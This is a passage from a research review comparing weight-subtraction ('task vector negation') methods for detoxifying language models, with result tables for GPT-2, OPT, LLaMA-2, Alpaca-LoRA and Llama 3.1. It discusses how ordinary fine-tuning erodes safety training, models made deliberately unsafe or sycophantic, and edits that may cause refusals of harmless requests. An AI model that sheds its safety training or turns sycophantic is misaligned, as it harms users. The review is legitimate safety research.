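| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.7 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 39.5 / 39.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 48.1 | 43.4 | 45.6 | 44.4 / 48.1 |
| Average of the four control tasks | 35.9 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 34.2 / 34.7 |
| Perplexity on WikiText | 6.10 | 7.69 | 6.53 | – |

On the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts used by Wang, Yue and colleagues, plain negation removed 66 percent of the toxicity. Negated full fine-tuning removed the same proportion from GPT-2 Large in the 2023 repeat. On ToxiGen, plain negation removed only 8 percent. It clearly failed there, but it is too strong to say that it failed to reduce toxicity in general.

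The damage is harder to dispute. The maths score held up, but accuracy on BBH fell by nearly nine points and perplexity rose by 1.59, about three times the increase allowed in the GPT-2 experiments.

Wang, Yue and colleagues don't fully explain how they built the task vector. They describe the method in general as adding a weight difference, but in an appendix they say they used task vectors because training on the non-toxic comments in a Jigsaw dataset had made the model more toxic. Some of those comments were mislabeled insults. This suggests that they trained on the toxic comments instead and subtracted the result. In the appendix they describe varying the number of training epochs but give no λ. More epochs reduced toxicity further, but by the time it came near the level that Model Surgery reached, the model's general abilities had dropped sharply.

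Tuning the number of epochs is also slow, since they report that training takes 6.9 hours on one A100 GPU. A sweep over λ at each epoch might have found a better trade-off.

Their own method uses a simple classifier instead of a task vector. They train the classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's internal state, then add the direction it learned to about 1 percent of the weights.

### What the filtered version gained

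Damirchi and colleagues reduced toxicity on ToxiGen from 79.1 to 32.1 percent. They describe this as 47 percent less toxicity, but it is a drop of 47 percentage points, or a 59 percent relative reduction. Scores on the control tasks fell by one to two points on average.

The comparison with plain negation is looser than it looks in the table, because the training setups differed. Wang, Yue and colleagues apparently trained on Jigsaw comments, then tested on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Damirchi and colleagues trained on parts of ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and tested on the held-out parts. They made a separate toxic vector from each dataset, so their control tasks have two scores. They also trained a much larger adapter, a variant of LoRA at rank 256 on every linear layer, for 7 epochs on one dataset and 15 on the other.

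Any of these differences could lower a ToxiGen score. The table has no row for subtracting their own toxic vector without filtering, so it can't isolate the effect of the filtering.

### Plain negation on other base models

In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested plain negation on three sizes of OPT, a family of base models that Meta released in 2022. Their setup is close to that of the GPT-2 experiments, with toxic Civil Comments text, LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices, the same opening about controversy, and Detoxify with a cutoff of 0.8. They sampled 200 outputs per model and used λ = 0.6 throughout.

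| Model | Toxic outputs (%), before → after | Average toxicity score, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 24.5 → 7.5 | 0.287 → 0.107 | 23.70 → 25.73 |
| OPT-350M | 18.5 → 4.0 | 0.225 → 0.053 | 18.56 → 20.26 |
| OPT-1.3B | 15.5 → 1.0 | 0.222 → 0.037 | 12.52 → 16.65 |

Toxicity fell substantially in all three models, but every edit would have exceeded the perplexity budget used for GPT-2. Perplexity rose by 4.1, or 33 percent, in OPT-1.3B, while a negated LoRA adapter at full strength had raised it by only 0.23 in GPT-2 Large.

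The choice of λ exaggerates the problem somewhat. Gao and colleagues plotted perplexity against λ for OPT-1.3B and report that negation severely harms the model above λ = 0.5, but their table compares the methods at 0.6. For LLaMA-2, they edited an instruction-tuned version and didn't run plain negation.

Lu and colleagues, whose comparison on GPT-2 XL appeared earlier, also tested the method on the base models LLaMA-2-7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B, choosing λ separately for each. The toxicity columns give the share of ToxiGen prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, first for the topics in the toxic training text and then for disability, which that text left out.

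| Model | λ | Toxicity, trained topics | Toxicity, new topic | Perplexity of its output | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.14 | 0.78 → 0.58 | 0.82 → 0.56 | 17.30 → 25.89 | 34.4 → 30.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.53 → 0.47 | 10.69 → 32.71 | 39.3 → 29.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.04 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.47 | 8.56 → 9.39 | 41.7 → 41.0 |

LLaMA-2-7B barely changed. The one visible drop in toxicity, from 0.49 to 0.47, is about as large as the variation between random seeds. Falcon-7B became somewhat less toxic, but the edit removed about two thirds of its margin over guessing on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25 percent. OPT-6.7B responded best. Its improvement is proportionally larger when counted per continuation, with the toxic share falling from about 5.9 to 3.4 percent if every prompt were equally risky.

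The perplexity figures are not comparable with those for GPT-2 or OPT-1.3B. Lu and colleagues measured how predictable each model's output was to LLaMA-2-7B, so a low figure means the text is fluent by that model's measure. They also set an unusual limit, allowing negation a perplexity up to 10 percent above the highest that their own method produced on the same model. For LLaMA-2-7B this works out at 9.9, which is 16 percent above the unedited model. For Falcon-7B it works out at 34.8, more than three times the original figure, because their own method had badly damaged Falcon at one of its two settings. OPT-6.7B ended at 25.89, although the same rule would give a limit of about 18.

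### What the newer methods take out first

Both filtering methods are based on the idea that the toxic task vector also contains useful skills, so subtracting all of it removes those skills along with the toxicity. Damirchi and colleagues compare the toxic vector with the task vectors of other LLaMA-2 models, fine-tuned on data such as physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire. They discard the part of the toxic vector that it shares with the others and subtract the rest. Gao and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the model on non-toxic comments, add that change to the model, and then subtract only the largest parts of the toxic change.

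The diagnosis has some direct support. Damirchi and colleagues repeated their edit with different collections of comparison models and different subtraction strengths. Up to a point, stronger subtraction reduced toxicity and left the control tasks alone, but past that point accuracy fell. It fell fastest when they had filtered the vector against only two other models and most slowly when they used the whole collection, as one would expect if filtering removes useful skills from the vector. They tested only filtered vectors, though, so the results don't show where plain negation would have started to do harm. Their coefficients, some of which are near 5, also don't transfer to an unfiltered vector, because it is longer.

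Gao and colleagues provide more evidence about which part matters, because they tested their method on OPT-1.3B with each of its two components removed in turn.

| Edit to OPT-1.3B | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 12.52 |
| Plain negation | 1.0 | 16.65 |
| Filtering only | 1.5 | 16.60 |
| Non-toxic comments only, no filtering | 1.0 | 12.68 |
| Both | 0.0 | 12.59 |

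Filtering alone gave almost the same result as plain negation. Adding the change learned from non-toxic comments removed nearly all the damage, with or without the filter. The difference between 1.0 and 0.0 percent is two outputs.

This fits the cancellation argument from the first-order formula, in which a second copy trained on polite comments protects words that are common in comments generally. But the improvement may also come from training on clean comments, which reduces toxicity by itself, as it did in GPT-2 Large, and may repair some of the harm that subtraction does. Gao and colleagues add the clean change at full strength and subtract 0.6 of the toxic one, so the two don't simply cancel. The method needs no matrix decomposition, only one more short fine-tuning run and about 23,000 non-toxic comments.

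### Why did plain negation look better on GPT-2?

The choice of toxic text probably explains some of the ToxiGen result. ToxiGen prompts often express hostility to a group without swearing, whereas the Jigsaw examples that Wang, Yue and colleagues print are mostly quarrels and crude remarks. Three of their other baselines, built in different ways, also scored between 68.7 and 73.5 on ToxiGen, so negation's 73.1 was not unusually bad. But the toxic text can't be the main cause of the damage, because Gao and colleagues used the same source of toxic text and the same cutoff as the GPT-2 experiments, and plain negation still raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity by a third.

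Stricter control tasks don't fully explain the difference between the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 results either. The LLaMA-2 edit would have failed the old test too, because it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by three times the permitted amount. BBH and MMLU did reveal losses that nobody had looked for in GPT-2, and GPT-2 may well have had some.

Stricter testing does change how much confidence a good perplexity figure deserves. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), researchers switched off components of Llama 3.2 3B that they had linked to toxicity. Doing this in the feed-forward layers raised perplexity by 22 percent on text from RealToxicityPrompts and more than tenfold, from 13 to 135, on another dataset of toxic sentences. This was a different kind of edit from weight subtraction, but it shows how much perplexity results can depend on the test text.

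The strength of the edit is hard to separate from the effort spent on tuning, because everyone who has published plain negation on a base model larger than GPT-2 Large was promoting a rival method. Gao and colleagues tabulated it at a λ they knew to be harmful, while Wang, Yue and colleagues varied the number of epochs. Lu and colleagues tuned it most carefully and got the worst result of all on LLaMA-2, which counts against the idea that poor tuning explains all the weak results. But Ilharco and colleagues invented the method they tested on GPT-2, so the early results may be too favorable.

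Differences between the models probably matter too. When Lu and colleagues applied the same λ of 0.14 to three models of nearly equal size, the perplexity of the output was 26 for OPT-6.7B, 73 for LLaMA-2-7B and 276 for Falcon-7B. λ, the toxic dataset and the control task were the same for all three, so they can't explain the gap. It could still come from the length of τ, if toxic fine-tuning moved Falcon's weights further than OPT's.

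The values of λ suggest that the task vectors may be long. Lu and colleagues used 0.04 for GPT-2 XL, while the 2023 experiment used 0.5 for full fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large at the same learning rate. Lu and colleagues trained for three epochs in batches of four, which comes to nearly 19,000 updates, compared with about 5,000 in the earlier run. More updates usually move the weights further, but that alone probably doesn't explain a twelvefold difference in λ.

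A sweep of λ on LLaMA-2-7B, using Civil Comments and the original perplexity budget, would show whether the method is weaker on this model or whether the later experiments only tested it under worse conditions.

### Does a larger model respond better?

In GPT-2, negation removed a larger share of toxic outputs as the model grew. The OPT models show the same pattern up to 1.3 billion weights, with negation removing 69 percent of toxic outputs in OPT-125M, 78 percent in OPT-350M and 94 percent in OPT-1.3B. The evidence is thin, with only 200 outputs per model. The test used for GPT-2 gives a z of about 2.0 for the difference between OPT-125M and OPT-1.3B, right at the usual threshold for significance.

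Perplexity also rose more in the largest OPT model, by 33 percent compared with about 9 percent in the two smaller ones. For GPT-2, the researchers chose λ to limit this increase, so it stayed small and the sizes could be compared more cleanly. At a fixed λ, the largest OPT model may have received a stronger edit. Its toxic copy wrote toxic text 52 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for OPT-125M's, although the original model was less toxic than OPT-125M.

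There is no trend at around 7 billion weights. The results from Lu and colleagues range from a fall of a quarter in OPT-6.7B to none in LLaMA-2-7B. Their GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, went from 0.41 to 0.38 on the new topic and lost two points on MMLU. If size mattered most, the three larger models should have had more similar results. No single study has tested plain negation across one model family from a few hundred million weights to 7 billion or more, which is needed to answer the question.

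The evidence for models above 7 billion parameters is only indirect. Wang, Yue and colleagues tested their own weight-editing method on LLaMA-2-70B, without a plain-negation baseline. It cut ToxiGen toxicity by 20 percent, compared with 50 percent in the 7B model.

Published tests of plain negation on base models seem to stop with the LLaMA-2 generation, now three years old. There may be tests on Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma or Mistral, but recent detoxification papers on such models use other techniques. Wang, Yue and colleagues edited Mistral-7B, but only with their own method. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) reports 38 percent less toxicity in Mistral-7B from changing the model's internal signals, and *Where Does Toxicity Live?* weakens or disables components of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2B. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still uses the four models that Lu and colleagues chose: GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B,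 Falcon-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

Expense can't be the obstacle. Gao and colleagues needed only about two GPU-hours for a LoRA fine-tuning run on LLaMA-2-7B.

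## Does it work on instruction-tuned models?

The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2023 used subtraction to reduce Alpaca-LoRA's rate of toxic replies to provocative instructions from 20% to 6%, with little change in its replies to ordinary ones. Many newer chat models rarely write abuse, and researchers have mostly used subtraction on them to restore refusals that later fine-tuning had weakened.

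### The Alpaca-LoRA experiment

Zhang and colleagues needed a copy of Alpaca-LoRA that still followed instructions but answered them abusively. Civil Comments has many abusive comments but no instructions, so they showed a language model a toxic comment and asked which instruction had most likely led to it. GPT-4 wrote the first 103 instructions, which the researchers reviewed by hand. ChatGPT wrote the rest, given five of the reviewed instruction-comment pairs as examples each time. It sometimes refused because a comment was offensive. The researchers removed any output that wasn't an instruction, which left 26,792 pairs.

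In one pair, the comment calls someone a jackass for spending more on consultants than a veto had saved. The matching instruction asks what criticism is being made of someone who hired consultants. Training on abusive answers to polite questions like this teaches the model to be rude without provocation.

They continued training the Alpaca adapter on these pairs for nearly six epochs, then subtracted the resulting change using the two-adapter formula with λ = 0.4.

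GPT-4 wrote the test instructions to match comments from a separate part of Civil Comments, and the researchers picked 100 toxic and 100 normal ones. Detoxify scored the replies for toxicity, with a cutoff of 0.8, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness from 1 to 10. Human raters also compared the two models' replies to each instruction and chose a winner or a tie.

| Measure | Toxic instructions: original | Toxic instructions: edited | Normal instructions: original | Normal instructions: edited |
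|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies (%) | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average toxicity score | 0.321 | 0.158 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Helpfulness, rated by GPT-4 | 6.85 | 7.13 | 7.87 | 7.63 |
| Comparisons won (%) | 24 | 36 | 31 | 27 |
| Comparisons tied (%) | 40 | 40 | 42 | 42 |

### How strong is this evidence?

The drop in toxic replies is probably real, with a z of about 2.9 if we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples. Its size is uncertain because there were only 100 instructions. The edit removed 70 percent of the toxic replies, with a 95 percent interval from 28 to 87 percent.

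The human comparisons are less conclusive. On toxic instructions, the edited model won 36 of the 60 comparisons that didn't end in a tie. If raters had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15 percent of the time. The raters were the researchers, and although they saw each pair of replies in random order, an apology in place of an insult would often have revealed which model wrote it. On an initial set of 50 pairs, they agreed 78 percent of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when only one rater calls a tie.

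A separate problem is that GPT-4's helpfulness ratings seem to reward good behaviour as well as usefulness. When the researchers asked for an insult to someone on the internet, the original model wrote one and got a 1. The edited model wrote "Sorry, I can't do that" and got a 10. That difference adds 0.09 to an average over 100 instructions, so three like it would account for nearly all of the rise from 6.85 to 7.13. The ratings on normal instructions are a better test of whether the edit did harm, and helpfulness fell by 0.24 on those. The researchers call the two models comparable on these instructions, which is fair, although they give no error bars.

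The "toxic" instructions are also milder than the name suggests. Zhang and colleagues counted an instruction as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.01, whereas the cutoff for a toxic reply was 0.8. One instruction asks the model to describe people who express foolish opinions. Another asks whether it is pathetic to be unable to handle multiple accounts. The original model answered that it was pathetic, and the edited model answered that it was understandable. These instructions are useful for testing ordinary rudeness, but someone trying to make a chatbot abusive would write harsher ones. The test instructions also came from almost the same procedure as the training instructions, which probably favours the edit.

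Subtracting the weights did not remove all mild rudeness. When asked whether Justin Trudeau is intelligent, both models gave the same answer, that he is not. Detoxify scored that reply at 0.023, which counts as harmless.

### Refusals that nobody taught

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the model refused to insult someone, because the instruction-tuning data contained nothing like that refusal. The model didn't learn it from the toxic pairs either, since they all end in abuse.

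The first-order formula suggests an explanation. Negation also raises the probability of whatever toxic fine-tuning made less likely. Training a model to answer every request with abuse makes it less likely to apologise, so the edited model becomes more likely to apologise.

Suppose that, when asked for an insult, the original model starts its reply with an apology 10 percent of the time and with an insult 30 percent of the time, and that toxic training changes these figures to 1 and 70 percent. At λ = 0.4, the formula gives the apology a probability of about 20 percent after rescaling, and the insult about 17 percent. The apology is now more likely than the insult, although none of the toxic examples contained one. If this explanation is right, the original model could already refuse, which is plausible for a model trained on web text in which people often decline things.

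The researchers print one such refusal but don't report how many there were. The number matters because a model that refuses more insults may also refuse more harmless requests. Their test on 100 normal instructions would have shown frequent refusals of harmless requests, but not occasional ones.

### Why the toxic text took the form of instructions

Training on the comments alone, as in the GPT-2 experiments, would have been easier, but abuse learned that way may carry over only partly to an instruction-tuned model's replies. A task vector captures changes in what the model writes in the contexts it saw during training. Training on bare comments mostly changes how the model continues a comment, whereas an instruction-tuned model normally receives a request in a fixed format, followed by a marker that its reply should begin.

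Training on bare comments would also teach the copy to write comments instead of answering requests. Subtracting that change wouldn't affect toxicity much, but it would alter how the model follows instructions. When the toxic text answers an instruction, both the original and the toxic copy still answer, so they give similar probabilities to the words needed to answer, and the edit changes those probabilities little. The toxic replies still differ from Alpaca's usual ones in length and style, so subtraction affects those too. Zhang and colleagues didn't test training on bare comments, so this argument for instruction data is based on the formula, not a measurement.

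### A second test with the same instructions

In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) reused the toxic pairs and the 200 test instructions. They trained their own adapters for LLaMA-7B on two other instruction datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. Without any edit, the Alpaca-GPT4 model gave toxic replies to 12.5 percent of the test instructions, close to Alpaca-LoRA's average of 10 percent on the same instructions.

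Their method, Ext-Sub, filters the toxic adapter before subtracting it, as the newer methods tried on LLaMA-2 did. It splits each row of the toxic adapter's weight change into a part shared with the instruction adapter and a remainder, and subtracts only the remainder. They report that this removes toxicity significantly better than direct subtraction. It also works with larger values of the coefficient λ. The best values were 2.0 for Alpaca-GPT4 and 1.4 for WizardLM, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 for direct subtraction. In their truthfulness experiments, direct subtraction led to worse answers and repetitive text as λ grew.

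This looks like bad news for the Alpaca-LoRA result, but the baseline isn't the formula that Zhang and colleagues used on Alpaca. Hu and colleagues compute

new adapter = instruction adapter − λ · toxic adapter

whose coefficients add up to 1 − λ. Any skill that the two adapters share equally therefore drops to 60 percent of its strength at λ = 0.4. In Zhang and colleagues' formula the coefficients add up to 1, so a shared skill keeps its full strength.

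Ext-Sub turns out to be close to that older formula. Write a for a row of the instruction adapter's weight change and t for the matching row of the toxic one. Working through the definitions, the part that Ext-Sub removes is

½ · (t − (|t| / |a|) · a)

where |t| and |a| are the lengths of the rows. If the two rows are equally long, the new row is a − (λ/2)(t − a), which is exactly Zhang and colleagues' formula at half the coefficient. When the lengths differ, Ext-Sub first rescales the instruction row to match the toxic one. The comparison is therefore better read as evidence for subtracting the difference between two adapters, and against subtracting a whole toxic adapter that also knows how to follow instructions.

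### What if the model already refuses?

Alpaca-LoRA would insult a stranger when asked. Developers now usually train models not to do this before release, which leaves less toxicity for negation to remove. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured how much less by running 2,400 prompts through base models from Meta and Google and the instruction-tuned versions those companies released. A thousand prompts were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, another thousand came from its most severely toxic prompts, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote one reply of up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.

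They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. This took one pass over the data with LoRA on a single modest GPU. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs. Microsoft hadn't released base versions of its Phi models.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After further tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
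| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

The developers' instruction tuning lowered the rate in all four models that have a base version, though by very different amounts. The classifier detects abuse directed at groups of people, so it would miss many personal insults, and its rates can't be compared with Detoxify's.

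Gemma-2-2B wrote toxic text only 0.6 percent of the time, which left about 14 toxic outputs to remove. Showing that an edit had halved that rate, with a z of 2, would take about 4,000 outputs from each model, four times as many as the GPT-2 experiments used. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 leaves more room for a reduction, because it still wrote toxic text 7.2 percent of the time on the severely toxic prompts.

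Negation could still work on a model with a low starting rate of toxicity. Toxic fine-tuning can greatly increase abuse in a polite model, and the formula predicts the largest proportional drop in such cases. But much of what the fine-tuning changes is probably the model's willingness to refuse, so subtracting that change should make the model refuse more readily in general. The developer would have to check for refusals of harmless requests as well as for toxicity.

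The last column of the table matters more for anyone who plans to edit a model. Harmless fine-tuning raised toxicity by at least 2.5 percentage points in every family except Llama-2. Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but test neither. Fine-tuning may undo the safety training and move the model back towards the base model, or the model may learn the patterns of the new data, in which case different models should end up with similar toxicity rates.

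The table somewhat supports the second explanation. The Dolly versions ended between 5.8 and 8.8 percent, a narrower range than the 0.6 to 6.3 percent they started from. Gemma-2B also ended well above its base model, which forgetting alone wouldn't explain.

Models that others had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face varied just as unpredictably. An "uncensored" version of Llama-2's chat model had a rate of 10.0 percent, while a version of Gemma-2-2B altered for a similar purpose had a rate of 0.8 percent. None of these models had published safety results.

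A detoxified model could plausibly lose its improvement in the same way if someone fine-tuned it afterwards. The Alpaca-LoRA experiment didn't include that test.

### Subtraction as a repair

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria restored safety lost during fine-tuning by adding a "safety vector" to the model's weights, a method they call RESTA. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's instruction-tuned LLaMA-2, after fine-tuning the model on harmless data in Chinese, Hindi and English and on code and mathematics.

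The obvious way to get a safety vector is to subtract the base model from the chat model. That difference also contains everything else the developers taught the model, including how to be helpful, so the researchers made an unsafe copy of the chat model instead. They wrote 550 harmful questions in 11 categories and put them to a version of the model whose safety had already slipped after ordinary fine-tuning. From the answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe they sampled 100, and they trained the chat model on those questions and answers. Then

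safety vector = chat model − unsafe copy

repaired model = fine-tuned model + γ · safety vector
= fine-tuned model − γ · (unsafe copy − chat model)

The bracketed term in the last line is a task vector for harmful answers, so RESTA is task-vector negation with γ as the scaling coefficient. γ was 0.5 in all experiments, which used separate vectors for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful questions that GPT-4 judged harmful. Each figure for a fine-tuned or repaired model is an average over the five fine-tuning datasets. These averages were recalculated from the individual scores because some of the published averages don't match them.

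| Test | Original chat model | LoRA: fine-tuned → repaired | Full fine-tuning: fine-tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA (the 550 questions) | 2.2 | 33.6 → 13.2 | 22.2 → 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 → 5.9 | 10.6 → 1.5 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5 | 29.7 → 10.3 | 16.5 → 3.6 |
| DangerousQA | 1.5 | 7.8 → 2.5 | 5.7 → 0.8 |

The repair removed at least 60 percent of the harmful answers on every test. The CatQA results could have been inflated because the safety vector came from a hundred of its questions, but the proportional drop was at least as large on HarmfulQA, which covers different topics. Randomly discarding 30 percent of the fine-tuning change and scaling up the rest before the repair helped a little more with LoRA, bringing the rate of harmful answers on CatQA down to 12.2 percent.

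Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the method only slightly reduced performance on the tasks the models had been fine-tuned for, by an average of 2.41 percent with LoRA and 0.47 percent with full fine-tuning. When they varied γ on the model tuned on Chinese data, its performance stayed close to the original up to γ = 1, by which point it was about as safe as the original chat model. So γ = 0.5 may have been too cautious. The performance tests all measure abilities such as solving maths problems and answering multiple-choice questions, so they would not catch a model that had started refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

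An English safety vector also helped in other languages, though less. On the Vietnamese version of CatQA, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.6 to 27.4 percent for the two LoRA models tested, compared with 10.2 percent for the original chat model. On the Chinese version, it fell from 55.1 to 37.8 percent. The paper's Chinese results for repaired models after full fine-tuning match its Vietnamese results for LoRA to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

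Unlike the Alpaca-LoRA experiment, RESTA measures harmfulness, and harmful answers such as instructions for making drugs or malware can be polite. RESTA's task is also easier, because it moves a damaged model back towards a safe one that its developers had already trained, whereas the Alpaca edit pushed the model past its starting point, to a level of politeness that no training run had reached. RESTA's success is good evidence that a vector made from 100 examples can point in a useful direction, but weaker evidence that subtraction can improve a chat model that already behaves well.

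### Subtracting a model from its opposite

Contrastive weight steering, a newer variant from 2025, fine-tunes two copies of a model, one on examples of a behaviour and one on examples of its opposite, and subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's instead of subtracting the original model's. For toxicity, the second copy would be trained on polite answers to the same questions. Whatever both copies learn should then mostly cancel, as it does when the second copy is trained on non-toxic comments.

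In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared this with ordinary one-sided task vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested three traits: "evil", hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait.

The low starting rate was a problem here too, because Llama 3.1 has an evil score of 0.00 under ordinary conditions, which leaves nothing to suppress. The suppression tests evidently induced each trait first, since the unedited model starts them with scores above 90. The table gives the Llama results. The unedited model scores 77.1 percent on the GSM8K maths problems.

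| Trait | Score before editing | One-sided vector | Contrastive vector | GSM8K, one-sided | GSM8K, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 75.6 | 0.3 |
| Sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

The contrastive vector suppressed every trait more than the one-sided vector did. For evil in Qwen, it lowered the score from 69.9 to 0.0, while the one-sided vector lowered it only to 24.5. When the researchers added the vectors to strengthen a trait instead, each type did better in three of six comparisons. This pattern is what one would expect if a one-sided vector carries some of the model's general skills along with the trait, because adding those skills does less harm than removing them.

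Perin and colleagues used both fine-tuned vectors as baselines for a method that needs no fine-tuning. It records the model's internal state as the model writes answers with and without the trait, then turns the difference into a rank-1 change to selected weight matrices. Each change has the same overall size as the matrix it modifies, so the coefficient gives the size of the edit relative to the weights. This avoids the difficulty of comparing λ across task vectors of different lengths. On Llama 3.1, the method suppressed all three traits more than either fine-tuned vector did, and GSM8K accuracy either rose or stayed within half a point of the original.

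None of these tests measured toxicity, and a model with an evil persona can still be polite. But they show that a model can seem mostly fine after a subtraction that has badly damaged it. After the contrastive edit against hallucination, Llama 3.1 solved almost none of the maths problems, yet its accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell only from 68.3 to 64.2 percent. It kept 94 percent of its original MMLU score, so if MMLU had been the only control task, the 95 percent rule that Ilharco and colleagues applied to their image classifiers would only narrowly have rejected the edit.

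## Do the toxicity scores show what they seem to show?

The toxicity figures for GPT-2 and Alpaca-LoRA come almost entirely from Detoxify, a classifier trained on labelled online comments. They show that the edited models write less text that Detoxify marks as toxic. Whether the models are also less abusive depends on what Detoxify learned and which outputs it scored.

### The same labels on both sides

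Unitary trained each of Detoxify's three main variants on data from a different public competition run by Jigsaw, according to *unbiased toxic roberta*, Unitary's documentation page for one of the variants.

| Variant | Comments it learned from |
|---|---|
| original | Wikipedia comments |
| unbiased | Civil Comments |
| multilingual | Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments |

In September 2021, Unitary replaced the "unbiased" weights with a version trained on the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data. Ilharco et al. and Zhang et al. ran their experiments after that change, but they don't say which variant they used when they describe the GPT-2 tests.

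If the scores came from "unbiased", the classifier was trained on the same human ratings used to pick the toxic comments for fine-tuning. Errors in those ratings then favour negation in two ways. Suppose the raters tended to mark sarcasm about politicians as toxic. Sarcastic comments would pass the 0.8 filter, the toxic copy would learn to write them, and negation would make them rarer. The classifier would score this as a drop in toxicity, even if most readers saw no abuse in the sarcasm. Now suppose the raters overlooked polite contempt. Few such comments would reach the fine-tuning data, so negation would do little to reduce contempt. The classifier would give contempt a low score in both the original and edited models, so the scores would miss this failure.

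The "original" variant would weaken this link but not remove it. Its comments come from Wikipedia, but its raters used the same scale as the Civil Comments raters.

One of the published samples suggests that Detoxify raises false alarms. The toxic LoRA copy of GPT-2 wrote that it didn't need to choose between being progressive and being conservative, and went on: "I am a human, a free person who makes my own choices." Detoxify scored this 0.96, above the cutoff of 0.8. The text is harmless, though it sounds like a comment thread about politics. Nobody has published how many of the original model's 58 outputs scored as toxic were false alarms, though one person could read them all in an hour.

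A bias shared by the training labels and the toxicity scores can't explain the whole result. It should also have helped fine-tuning on comments those labels marked as clean, but that method left more toxic outputs than subtracting the toxic weights did.

An independent judge would need a standard for toxicity that didn't come from these labels. Perspective, which Ilharco and colleagues used for their second test, is only partly independent, because its developer, Jigsaw, also built a public competition on about two million Civil Comments. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar problem with Perspective, whose scores were used to label training text for detoxification methods and then to grade the resulting models. Human readers who don't know which model wrote which output would be a better check. They should read a sample of the outputs that passed as well as the ones that failed, since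 the passes would include any abuse that Detoxify missed.

Changing the training text could also help. In *Reveal and Release*, the model generates the text used for the edit, so that text doesn't have to be selected using Civil Comments labels. If Detoxify then scored the edited model, at least the training text and the scorer would no longer depend on the same labels.

### Text that passes because it says nothing

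A model that printed "the" over and over would almost certainly score as non-toxic, because Detoxify doesn't measure whether a text makes sense or follows from the prompt.

The scores of broken models also vary erratically. The (IA)³ adapter with the wrong sign rule produced no toxic outputs at λ = 0.6, but at λ = 1 Detoxify marked 8.7 percent of its outputs as toxic, a higher share than for the unedited model. Unitary trained Detoxify on human-written comments, so its scores for gibberish are more or less arbitrary.

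Perplexity on Wikipedia text detects failures this large, but it is much less useful when the model writes good English about something else. The negated LoRA model's published samples include the one about the art festival and another about how to introduce detail into a story. Both scored below 0.0004 for toxicity.

Toxicity scores could drop sharply just because the edited model changes the subject. Suppose the original model continues the prompt with a political argument half the time, a tenth of those arguments are abusive, and nothing else it writes is toxic. Its toxic generation rate is then 5 percent. If an edit makes the model argue only 5 percent of the time, the rate falls tenfold to 0.5 percent, even though a tenth of its arguments are still abusive.

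Perplexity on WikiText-103 probably wouldn't reveal whether the edit damaged the model's ability to argue about political subjects such as taxes, because a model could lose most of that ability and still predict encyclopedia articles well. Perplexity on polite comments about the same subjects would be a better control. Civil Comments has plenty of these, and if the edit made them much harder to predict, the model must have lost more than its ability to produce insults.

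Later experiments that measure the perplexity of the model's own output, as Lu and colleagues did for LLaMA-2, have a different weakness. A second model scores the text, and it assigns repeated words a high probability after the first few repeats, so output that only repeats "the" could score well on both toxicity and fluency. Counting the distinct phrases in the output would reveal the repetition, as would reading a page of the text.

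### One prompt and one way of sampling

Each toxic generation rate for GPT-2 comes from a thousand continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial". That is enough to measure the model's behaviour after those words fairly precisely, but even ten thousand would be little evidence of how it behaves after other openings. The choice of opening may also favour the method. It reads like the start of an online comment, and τ comes from fine-tuning on online comments, so the edit should have the most effect here.

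Ilharco and colleagues partly answer this objection with their runs on RealToxicityPrompts. They also report similar qualitative results from early experiments with other prompts, but they published no rates for those prompts.

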